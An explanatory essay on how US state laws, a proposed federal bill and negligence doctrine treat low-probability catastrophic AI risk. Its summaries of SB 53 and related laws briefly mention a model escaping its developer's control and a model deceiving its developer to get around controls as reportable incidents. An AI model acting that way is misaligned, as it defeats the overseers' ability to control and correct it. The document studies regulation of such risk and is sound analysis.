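Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid this dispute by choosing policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They say such policies exist, but the only one their essay names is making government more responsive to new evidence. A precaution against extinction meets this standard only if its other benefits are enough to justify it.

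Some measures would plausibly be useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington told Conn that he wanted more work on machine-learning systems that can explain their results. A doctor who gets a recommendation from a program, for example, needs to know the reason for it. Weld also worried about how much power people give to simple automated systems, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Limits on what such software could do without approval would have been useful there. Phillips-Robins proposes that federal agencies report every year on catastrophic risks in their fields, with expert estimates and the uncertainty around them. This would cost little and might improve the evidence, which all sides of the debate criticize.

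Officials who adopt only the policies that would be worthwhile at zero extinction risk are making the same choice as someone who is sure the risk is zero. Those policies might not be enough if the risk turned out to be high. For example, requiring a program to explain its medical advice offers little protection against a system that nobody can shut down.

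## Frontier AI laws and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI catastrophes. These laws define catastrophic harm numerically, typically as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but describe its probability only with adjectives such as "foreseeable" and "material". In June 2026 the federal government intervened more directly by forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models.

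### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". It also prohibited the release of any model that posed such a risk. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

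The probability at which a risk becomes "unreasonable" depends on the potential harm and on what it would take to remove the risk. If a developer could remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass casualties with a week of testing, leaving it in place would probably be unreasonable. The same chance might be acceptable if removing it meant giving up a model that could cure common diseases. A court applying the bill would have had to weigh these factors together. The bill gave no formula for doing so, but it listed some relevant evidence, such as the quality of the developer's safety plan and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

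The state's attorney general could have sued for an injunction, damages and punitive damages. He could also have sought a penalty for a first violation of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost (up to $10 million if the computing cost $100 million). That penalty would have applied only if the violation had already done harm or posed an "imminent risk or threat to public safety".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science",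 including analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the governor called the risks urgent and then asked for caution. He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Newsom's two demands are partly compatible. Testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with making a pathogen before anyone makes one. Such tests can show that a route to catastrophe exists, but not how often people would try it or succeed. If Newsom also wanted evidence of how often, he might have had to wait for a catastrophe.

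### The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful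 human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day.

| Law | Size of harm | Words for likelihood | Main duties | Enforcement | Can victims sue under it? |
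|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | "Unreasonable risk" | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Attorney general | No, but other laws still apply |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | No, but other laws still apply |
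| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general | No, but other laws still apply |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No number | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | No |

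Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but sets no number for either. It defines systemic risk, the category for the most capable general-purpose models, by the models' wide reach or their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on matters such as public health and security. A voluntary 2025 code of practice asks developers to estimate both probability and severity but lets them do it in words, so a developer can call a disaster "unlikely" without giving a percentage.

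### Numbers for severity, adjectives for probability

The three American laws that are in force, or soon will be, closely fit this pattern. SB 1047 fits it less well because it specified an amount of property damage but never defined "mass casualties".

There are good reasons to treat the severity of harm and its probability differently. After an accident, investigators can count the dead and add up the damage, but they cannot measure how probable the accident was. Experts' forecasts of extinction from AI differ too much to support a legal limit on probability. If a legislature prohibited models with more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, it would have to rely largely on developers' own estimates, and a developer close to the limit would have an incentive to underestimate the risk.

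The words "foreseeable" and "material" do not exclude much. "Foreseeable" rules out disasters that nobody could have anticipated, but a careful developer can foresee many disasters that she thinks very improbable. "Material" is harder to interpret, and SB 53 doesn't define it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If judges interpret SB 53 the same way, a very small chance of a large enough disaster could count as material.

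New York's earlier bill used the phrase "probable consequence," which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a narrower standard. Lawyers often use that phrase for anything foreseeable, but a judge who took "probable" literally could have excluded the unlikely disasters the bill mainly addressed.

The laws use one number as a proxy for probability, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators cannot measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so they regulate models trained with enormous computing power, on the assumption that these are the most likely to be dangerous. Newsom had objected to this approach in SB 1047, but he accepted the same threshold in SB 53 a year later. The legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

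A fixed harm threshold also classifies risks differently than expected harm would. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1.1 billion in damage, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $900 million. The expected harm is $110,000 from the first and $90 million from the second, but only the first can pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A thousand separate accidents that killed ten people each would not count either, while 51 serious injuries and the extinction of humanity fall into the same category. The threshold works for deciding which dangers developers must report on, but developers can't use it to decide how much to spend on each.

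### What developers have to do about the risk

Under California's SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

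SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 does not, and it lets each developer choose its own thresholds for danger. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk, breaking that promise is a violation, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main duty is disclosure, as in environmental review, though SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

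The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe these duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* raises the maximum to $3 million for repeated violations, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports the same amounts for Illinois. A developer that compared only the fine with a $20 million safety programme might skip the programme. Developers may worry more about bad publicity and ordinary lawsuits, since California and New York both left existing claims for damages intact.

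Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. The law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, says in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors examine whether a developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. They can discover that a developer never ran the tests it promised. But they do not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass.

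### Kolt's case for preparedness

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues more fully for preparing for AI disasters that nobody can predict. He borrows "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who used it for extreme events that seem explicable only afterwards. Kolt thinks that AI companies will not guard against such events on their own, because they compete to build more capable systems and would bear little of the harm those systems might do to society as a whole. New models' abilities have also surprised researchers, so regulators cannot expect much warning.

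Kolt wants regulators to plan for large-scale harms, use several kinds of regulation in case one fails, and choose methods that still work when AI systems become more numerous and complex. He also wants them to test the regulations. For example, an agency could pay people to find vulnerabilities in AI systems, vary the rewards to see which work best, and then plant faults to check whether anyone finds them. Officials can measure how many planted faults people find even if they don't know how likely a real one is to cause disaster.

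Kolt's last principle is that cost-benefit comparisons should give more weight to the worst outcomes. He rejects the precautionary principle because it neglects what is lost by not using a technology, and he turns to maximin when probabilities are missing. But maximin gives all the weight to the worst outcome. An official who counts catastrophic losses double can still reject a precaution as too expensive, but one who strictly follows maximin cannot.

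The case for gathering evidence is stronger, and the state laws partly reflect it. Kolt complained that nobody had a system for reporting safety incidents during AI research and development. All three laws now cover incidents involving models that developers use internally. However, most of their definitions of a "critical safety incident" require that somebody has already died or been injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in doing so materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

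SB 1047 would have covered many more near misses than SB 53 does, because it required reports of incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. If someone stole a model but had not yet used it, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the developer might not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. This is a serious loss, because near misses are among the few kinds of evidence that could improve estimates for disasters that have never happened.

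California's whistleblower protection partly makes up for it. An employee who works on these risks can make a report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the public faces a "specific and substantial danger." She doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely or wait until someone gets hurt.

### Eighteen days under export controls

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of restrictions under US export controls. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes the models as the company's most advanced.

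Export controls ordinarily govern what companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals, not the safety of products used at home. But they let officials act quickly, without first persuading a judge that harm is likely. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies' actions. Neither newspaper reports what harm officials feared, how likely they thought it was, or why they changed course on 30 June.

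It is therefore hard to tell how closely the reasoning resembled Cheney's in 2001. Officials would have been following his rule if they had treated a small chance of disaster as a certainty, but an ordinary weighing of probability and harm can also justify a short suspension. For example, a suspension that cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a cyberattack that would do $50 billion in damage by more than one percentage point. The suspension mostly postponed the danger, rather than reducing it, unless someone used the 18 days to test the models, add safeguards or prepare likely targets.

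The clearer resemblance is that in both cases the executive branch acted on a security threat without having to convince a court. The consequences were very different, since the government could restore access to a model but could not undo an invasion. Still, an unexplained decision invites suspicion about motives, and the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. The ban doesn't show that the June suspension was retaliation, but that would have been easier to rule out if the government had published an account of the danger.

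### Imminent risk and a judge's order

Anthropic's proposal would make such a suspension harder. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to seek an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

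The News International describes the risk that the draft requires as "imminent". That word mainly concerns time, but people also use it to mean "likely". The draft appears to exclude a 90 percent chance of a pandemic in three years, even if it can only be prevented now. Whether the draft covers a 1 percent chance of a pandemic next month depends on how a judge distinguishes an imminent risk from an imminent harm. She might be quite sure that a model creates that risk and still refuse the order because a pandemic next month is unlikely.

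The Bush administration argued in 2002 for acting against threats before anyone knew when or where an attack would come. Anthropic's draft instead favors requiring that the harm be imminent, which a developer would understandably want after the June suspension. A judge would make officials present evidence and let the company answer it. But a fixed requirement of imminence does not adjust to the size of the harm. If blocking a model costs $100 million, an order to prevent a $1 billion loss is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of that loss by at least 10 percentage points. For a $100 billion loss, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

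The draft would give the judge better evidence than officials might have on their own. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on what the evaluators found.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Kolt's argument for using several regulators counts against this, especially because the draft also bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. If Commerce missed a danger, or ignored it for political reasons, nobody else could use the same power. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

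The Straits Times reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced that bill in the House in the summer of 2026. It would authorize the government to halt the deployment of dangerous models.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third approach. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026) reports that they were considering a duty of care in September. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also discussing limits on state laws and a role for federal courts when the government wanted to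 block a model. All of these plans were still proposals in early November. President Trump had suggested in September that he would not sign new rules because existing powers were adequate.

A duty of care would let officials intervene earlier than Anthropic's draft would, because they could demand precautions before danger was imminent. It would also shift part of the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that its precautions were reasonable. The strong precautionary principle shifts much more of the burden, because it requires the developer to show that its model is safe. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Without a definition, the duty could require anything from a routine test to a delay of several months, depending on how likely and how large the secretary thought the harm was.

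## Negligence and the Learned Hand formula

The senators have not settled what "reasonable steps" against an AI catastrophe would mean. Judges have been deciding what counts as reasonable care in negligence cases for much longer. The best-known American test, the Learned Hand formula, comes from a case about a barge carrying flour.

### The barge and the missing attendant

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. A tug came to move a barge from the next pier, and two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines badly. All six barges broke loose and drifted downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it dumped its cargo and sank. Its attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges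 broke loose.

The case reached the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was away. Earlier decisions had gone both ways, and Hand explained why no general rule could reconcile them. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if

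B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or a harbour is crowded, and that a bargee must sometimes be able to go ashore because the barge should not be his "prison". This bargee had made up a story to explain his absence, and the harbour was full of wartime traffic. The judges held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

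Hand's formula as written is correct only for a precaution that removes the whole risk, and a bargee on board would not have removed it all. The judges found that he could not have stopped the barges from breaking away, because the two men would have ignored his protests. But he would have noticed the leak and called for help. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision damage but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

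Economists avoid this problem by stating the test in marginal form. If ΔP is the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of a loss L, leaving it out is negligent when

B < ΔP × L.

This is the ordinary comparison of a precaution's cost with the expected harm it prevents.

### Cricket balls and burning oil

English judges faced a much smaller risk a few years later. In August 1947 a visiting batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club in Manchester hit a ball nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. It injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. Two people who had been club members for more than 30 years said the hit was altogether exceptional for that ground. Balls had reached the road about six times, over a period that one judge later gave as 28 years and another as 38.

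In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords ruled against Stone, who had been hit by a ball from a cricket club's ground. Lord Porter accepted that the club could foresee such an accident, but required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". Otherwise, he reasoned, nobody could safely drive a car. Six balls had been hit into the road in 28 years, or roughly one every five years. If one such ball in a thousand hit somebody, the club could expect an injury about once in 4,700 years.

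The club might have had to stop playing there to remove the risk, but Lord Reid did not rely on that. According to Casebriefs' summary, he would consider how likely an injury was and how serious it might be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. He thought that a club that could not play somewhere without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. This differs from Hand's test, under which a large enough burden of prevention can excuse even a large risk. *Six and out?*, a historical study of the case, adds that the club unusually had no liability insurance and that people attached great importance to cricket, so sympathy for the defendants may have influenced the decision.

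Lord Reid returned to small risks in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an appeal from Australia. Engineers on the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. Such oil is very hard to ignite on water, and the wharf's manager was assured that work could continue. Two days after the spill, hot metal probably fell on floating debris and set the oil alight. The trial judge put the ships' losses at £81,000 but rejected the negligence claim because the chance of a fire had been remote.

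The Privy Council reversed him on that point. It held that a reasonable person may neglect a small but real risk only if he has a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because spilling the oil was illegal and wasted money. Stopping the spill would have saved money, so B in Hand's formula was negative and any real risk was enough to make the engineer negligent.

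The wharf's owners had already sued over the same fire and lost, because the judge in their case found that nobody could have known the oil would burn. The owners had good reason not to argue otherwise, since their own welders had started the fire. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen it, so should the wharf's manager, and at that time the wharf's own negligence would have defeated the claim. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same risk, partly because the claimants had different reasons to look for evidence. The same could happen if an AI model injured many people in different ways.

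Lawyers still disagree about how far the English approach departs from Hand's. The American torts scholar Richard Wright, in *The refreshing SCC* (2008), an email to a discussion list for legal scholars, interprets the two decisions as making it negligent to create a substantial risk, whatever it costs to avoid, unless the risk benefits the people exposed to it. Later judges have been less strict. Anthony Gold's *Reasonable foreseeability Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* reports a 2020 cricket case in which the High Court said that *Bolton* requires judges to consider the available precautions as well as the chance and seriousness of an accident. The disagreement matters most for large risks. If an AI model created a substantial danger of mass deaths, its developer could argue under Hand's formula that removing the danger would have cost too much, but on Wright's view the developer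 would have to show that the risk benefited the people in danger.

### Whether negligence requires a number

The judges in these cases never asked a claimant to prove a numerical probability, even though the Hand formula is written as algebra. Lord Reid remarked that a mathematician with the data could have calculated the risk to Stone, then decided the case without that calculation. The judges sorted risks roughly into far-fetched, real but small, and substantial.

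The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow but do not have to, takes a similar approach. Section 3 lists the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its "foreseeable severity" and the burden of precautions as primary factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Zipursky (2009), who quotes the section in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, describes this as Hand's formula without the algebra. The word "foreseeable" changes the question slightly, to what a reasonable person would have thought at the time, which may differ from the true probability.

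An AI developer could not avoid this test by failing to investigate how dangerous its model was. Under the Restatement's comments, someone can be negligent without having noticed a risk, and reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is.

Juries normally decide whether the defendant met the standard, and a judge decides instead only if reasonable people could not disagree. Pattern jury instructions in most states refer to a reasonably careful person and give jurors no formula. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that, of the formula's three factors, only the burden of precautions could ever be estimated in figures, and often not even that. Judge Richard Posner, the formula's best-known supporter, conceded in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987) that litigants seldom give juries the information they would need to apply it. In that case, a guest had sued a hotel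 after an intruder attacked her in her room, and Posner upheld the verdict for the hotel.

Apart from the shortage of data, critics object more fundamentally that the formula requires jurors to compare injuries with money and treats the defendant's savings as equivalent to harm suffered by a stranger. Wright tries to avoid that equivalence by making an exception for benefits to the people at risk. An AI developer might qualify for the exception if its model also helped those people, for instance by improving their medical care. But they would not have agreed to accept the risk in exchange for that help, and the developer would keep much of the profit.

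An enormous loss dominates Hand's formula, as it does other calculations of expected harm, even when its probability is tiny. If the loss were human extinction, a jury that applied the formula literally would find almost every failure to take a precaution negligent. Courts can use the requirement of a real risk to exclude such claims before weighing the burden of precautions against the expected harm, but they still have to decide which risks are real.

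Courts also rely on custom. They usually treat failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so the claimant can avoid much of the argument about probability. This protects people less if the whole industry is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held a tug owner liable for not having working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

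### A $50 million safeguard

Suppose that a developer releases an AI model without a safeguard that would have cost $50 million. A criminal then uses the model in a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage, and the safeguard would have stopped him. The break-even reduction in probability is

$50 million / $100 billion = 1 in 2,000.

If the safeguard would have lowered the chance of such an attack by 1 in 100, it would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm, 20 times its cost, and leaving it out was plainly negligent. With a reduction of 1 in a million, the expected harm prevented would have been $100,000, far less than the safeguard cost, and leaving it out was plainly reasonable.

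Experts might honestly disagree by that much, and the verdict could then depend on how the jury combines their estimates with the standard of proof. If the evidence makes the reduction equally likely to lie in each tenfold range between one in a million and 1 in 100, there is only about a 33 percent chance that it exceeds 1 in 2,000. A juror who asks whether the safeguard was more likely than not worth its cost will therefore find for the developer. But the average reduction under the same assumption is about 1 in 920, which prevents roughly $109 million of expected harm. A juror who asks whether a careful developer, knowing only what the experts know, would have paid $50 million for the safeguard will therefore find for the victim.

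The second juror's approach seems better, because negligence concerns what the defendant should have done with the information available, and careful people insure against fire even when a fire is improbable. The standard of proof would then apply to the facts, such as what the developer's tests had shown. But this argument depends on the assumed spread of probabilities. If nobody can justify giving the high estimates as much weight as the low ones, the average is no better supported than the estimates themselves.

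Before they hear the evidence, jurors will also know that the attack happened, which can make it seem to have been probable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't. Jurors may not be able to ignore hindsight even if a judge tells them to.

The uncertainty matters much less when a precaution is cheap. If the developer had already built the safeguard and could turn it on for $50,000, the break-even reduction would be 1 in 2 million. Even the lowest expert estimate would justify the expense. This resembles the *Wagon Mound* case and suggests that the easiest AI claims to win will concern simple omissions, such as ignoring a known vulnerability.

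### Measuring the risk of misuse

The most direct evidence on how much AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience harmless tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

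About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

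To apply this estimate to the example, a court would also need to know how likely an attack was without AI. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 and AI multiplied it by 1.4, the models added a risk of 1 in 2,500, slightly too little to justify a $50 million safeguard against a $100 billion attack. At the top of the range, they added about 1 in 600, which would justify the safeguard, while at the bottom they made an attack less likely. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. It also provides little evidence about later and more capable models, or about how many people want to carry out an attack.

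For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median forecast was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, then fell to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and governments required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

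US agencies value a life at $10 million, so 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion. A $50 million safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by 1 in 20,000. The experts estimate that the full set of protections lowers it by 1.1 percentage points, so a developer's safeguard would be worth its cost if it contributed 1/220 of that reduction. If a jury accepted these forecasts, many failures to adopt safeguards would look negligent.

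Defence lawyers could readily attack the estimates because they come from judgment about events with few precedents, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach the specified ability only after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already done so in 2025. That mistake suggests that the experts were poor at predicting AI progress, though it does not show whether their estimate of the resulting danger was too high or too low.

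Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by dividing it into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) extends this method to AI. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the likelihood, severity and uncertainty for each route. In 2025 the research organisation SaferAI applied a related approach to cyberattacks. It built nine models of attacks and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It took inputs from human experts and from AI models standing in for experts, then combined these inputs in simulations.

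These methods would help a court even if the final figure were uncertain. A defence expert could dispute the assumed number of attackers without rejecting the rest of the model, and jurors could see which disagreement affected the result. Reactor engineers have failure records for valves and pumps, but the AI risk models depend largely on judgment at every step. Federal judges exclude expert testimony that doesn't rest on reliable methods, so some of these estimates might never reach a jury.

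### Duties to strangers

A claimant who shows that a safeguard was worth its cost must also prove that the developer owed her a duty. The Third Restatement makes this fairly easy. Under section 7, which Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* reproduces, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, though judges can make exceptions for reasons of principle or policy. Steenson (2023) notes that the Restatement excludes foreseeability from decisions about duty. A judge therefore should not dismiss a claim by ruling that a catastrophe was too improbable to create a duty, because the jury is supposed to consider its likelihood when deciding whether the developer was careless.

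Arizona's highest court rejected this approach in *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018), a case about asbestos that a worker had carried home on his clothes. It held that claimants must prove a duty in every negligence case and that the employer owed none to the public for such exposure. Arizona also excludes foreseeability from the question of duty, so evidence that an AI disaster was likely would not help a claimant establish one. The claimant would have to point to a recognised relationship or a public policy.

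Claims about misuse are also harder to make because someone else committed the crime. In a decision excerpted in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, the court explains that private citizens ordinarily have no duty to protect others from criminals. It quotes a leading treatise for the reason that crimes are usually so unlikely that the burden of constant precautions exceeds the risk. This reasoning applies Hand's comparison once to a whole class of cases. It is persuasive for a passer-by or a shopkeeper, but a developer with millions of users may be almost certain that some of them are criminals, and it can install one safeguard that covers every user.

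van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, report that courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's misuse only if it was unforeseeable. Developers have publicly acknowledged that criminals might misuse their models, so they would struggle to claim surprise. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from foreseeable misuse because they thought liability would be undesirable or hard to administer. The Third Circuit's refusal to hold fertiliser manufacturers liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing points the same way. AI developers may therefore face different rules in different states.

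Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey reach a similar view in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer on existing law published by RAND, a research organisation. They think developers already face considerable liability if they are careless in building, storing or releasing a model, and that neglecting the industry's leading safety practices increases their exposure. They also stress how uncertain the outcome of any particular claim would be.

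### Linking the harm to the omission

The claimant must also prove that the safeguard would probably have prevented her injury. In the $50 million example, this was an assumption. In practice, a criminal blocked by the safeguard might have used another company's model or managed without AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone who loses her bank password may never learn that AI was involved.

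A claimant who has only statistics can show that AI "more likely than not" caused an attack only if AI more than doubled the risk. Suppose AI makes an attack 1.4 times as likely. Of every 14 attacks, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that AI was responsible for a given one is 29 percent, which is too low. The forecasters' increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would meet the standard, since four out of five epidemics would be due to AI. It still would not show which developer's model the attacker had used, or that the missing safeguard would have stopped him, though chat logs might show both.

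The harm must also be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. Zipursky gives the Restatement's example of a father who hands a child a loaded gun, which she drops on somebody's foot, breaking a toe. The father was careless because the gun might go off, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard against biological weapons, and its model then gives a homeowner bad advice about wiring that burns down his house. The homeowner cannot use the danger of a pandemic to prove that the developer was negligent about the fire. In an ordinary negligence claim, the low-probability, high-impact argument helps only people who suffer the catastrophe or a smaller harm arising from the same danger.

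### Defendants who cannot pay

After a large enough catastrophe, plaintiffs who win may recover little of their losses, and a developer that cannot pay for the whole loss has too little reason to prevent it. If a developer could pay at most $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, it would expect to save money by negligently omitting a $50 million safeguard that reduced the probability of the loss by between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 400.

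Judges sometimes enlarge this gap by limiting liability that seems unfairly large. Van der Merwe and colleagues recommend regulation to deal with it, because a regulator can require a precaution before the loss occurs. Compulsory insurance could also help if insurers insisted on safeguards. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that catastrophic risks are a promising area for this, but that the market would need a carefully designed mandate.

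### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law, which includes negligence, should play a supporting role to regulation. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but they think tort law can fill the gap until adequate rules exist and remain useful afterwards. Courts can judge a new safety practice without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. A developer that complies with regulations can still be negligent, so it has a reason to do more than the regulations require.

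Another concern is that lawsuits take years, most end in settlements that set no precedent, and judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to assess safeguards. Liability works only if companies judge their own risks sensibly. A company that irrationally thinks its model is safe won't fear being sued and may release it sooner than a more careful competitor would.

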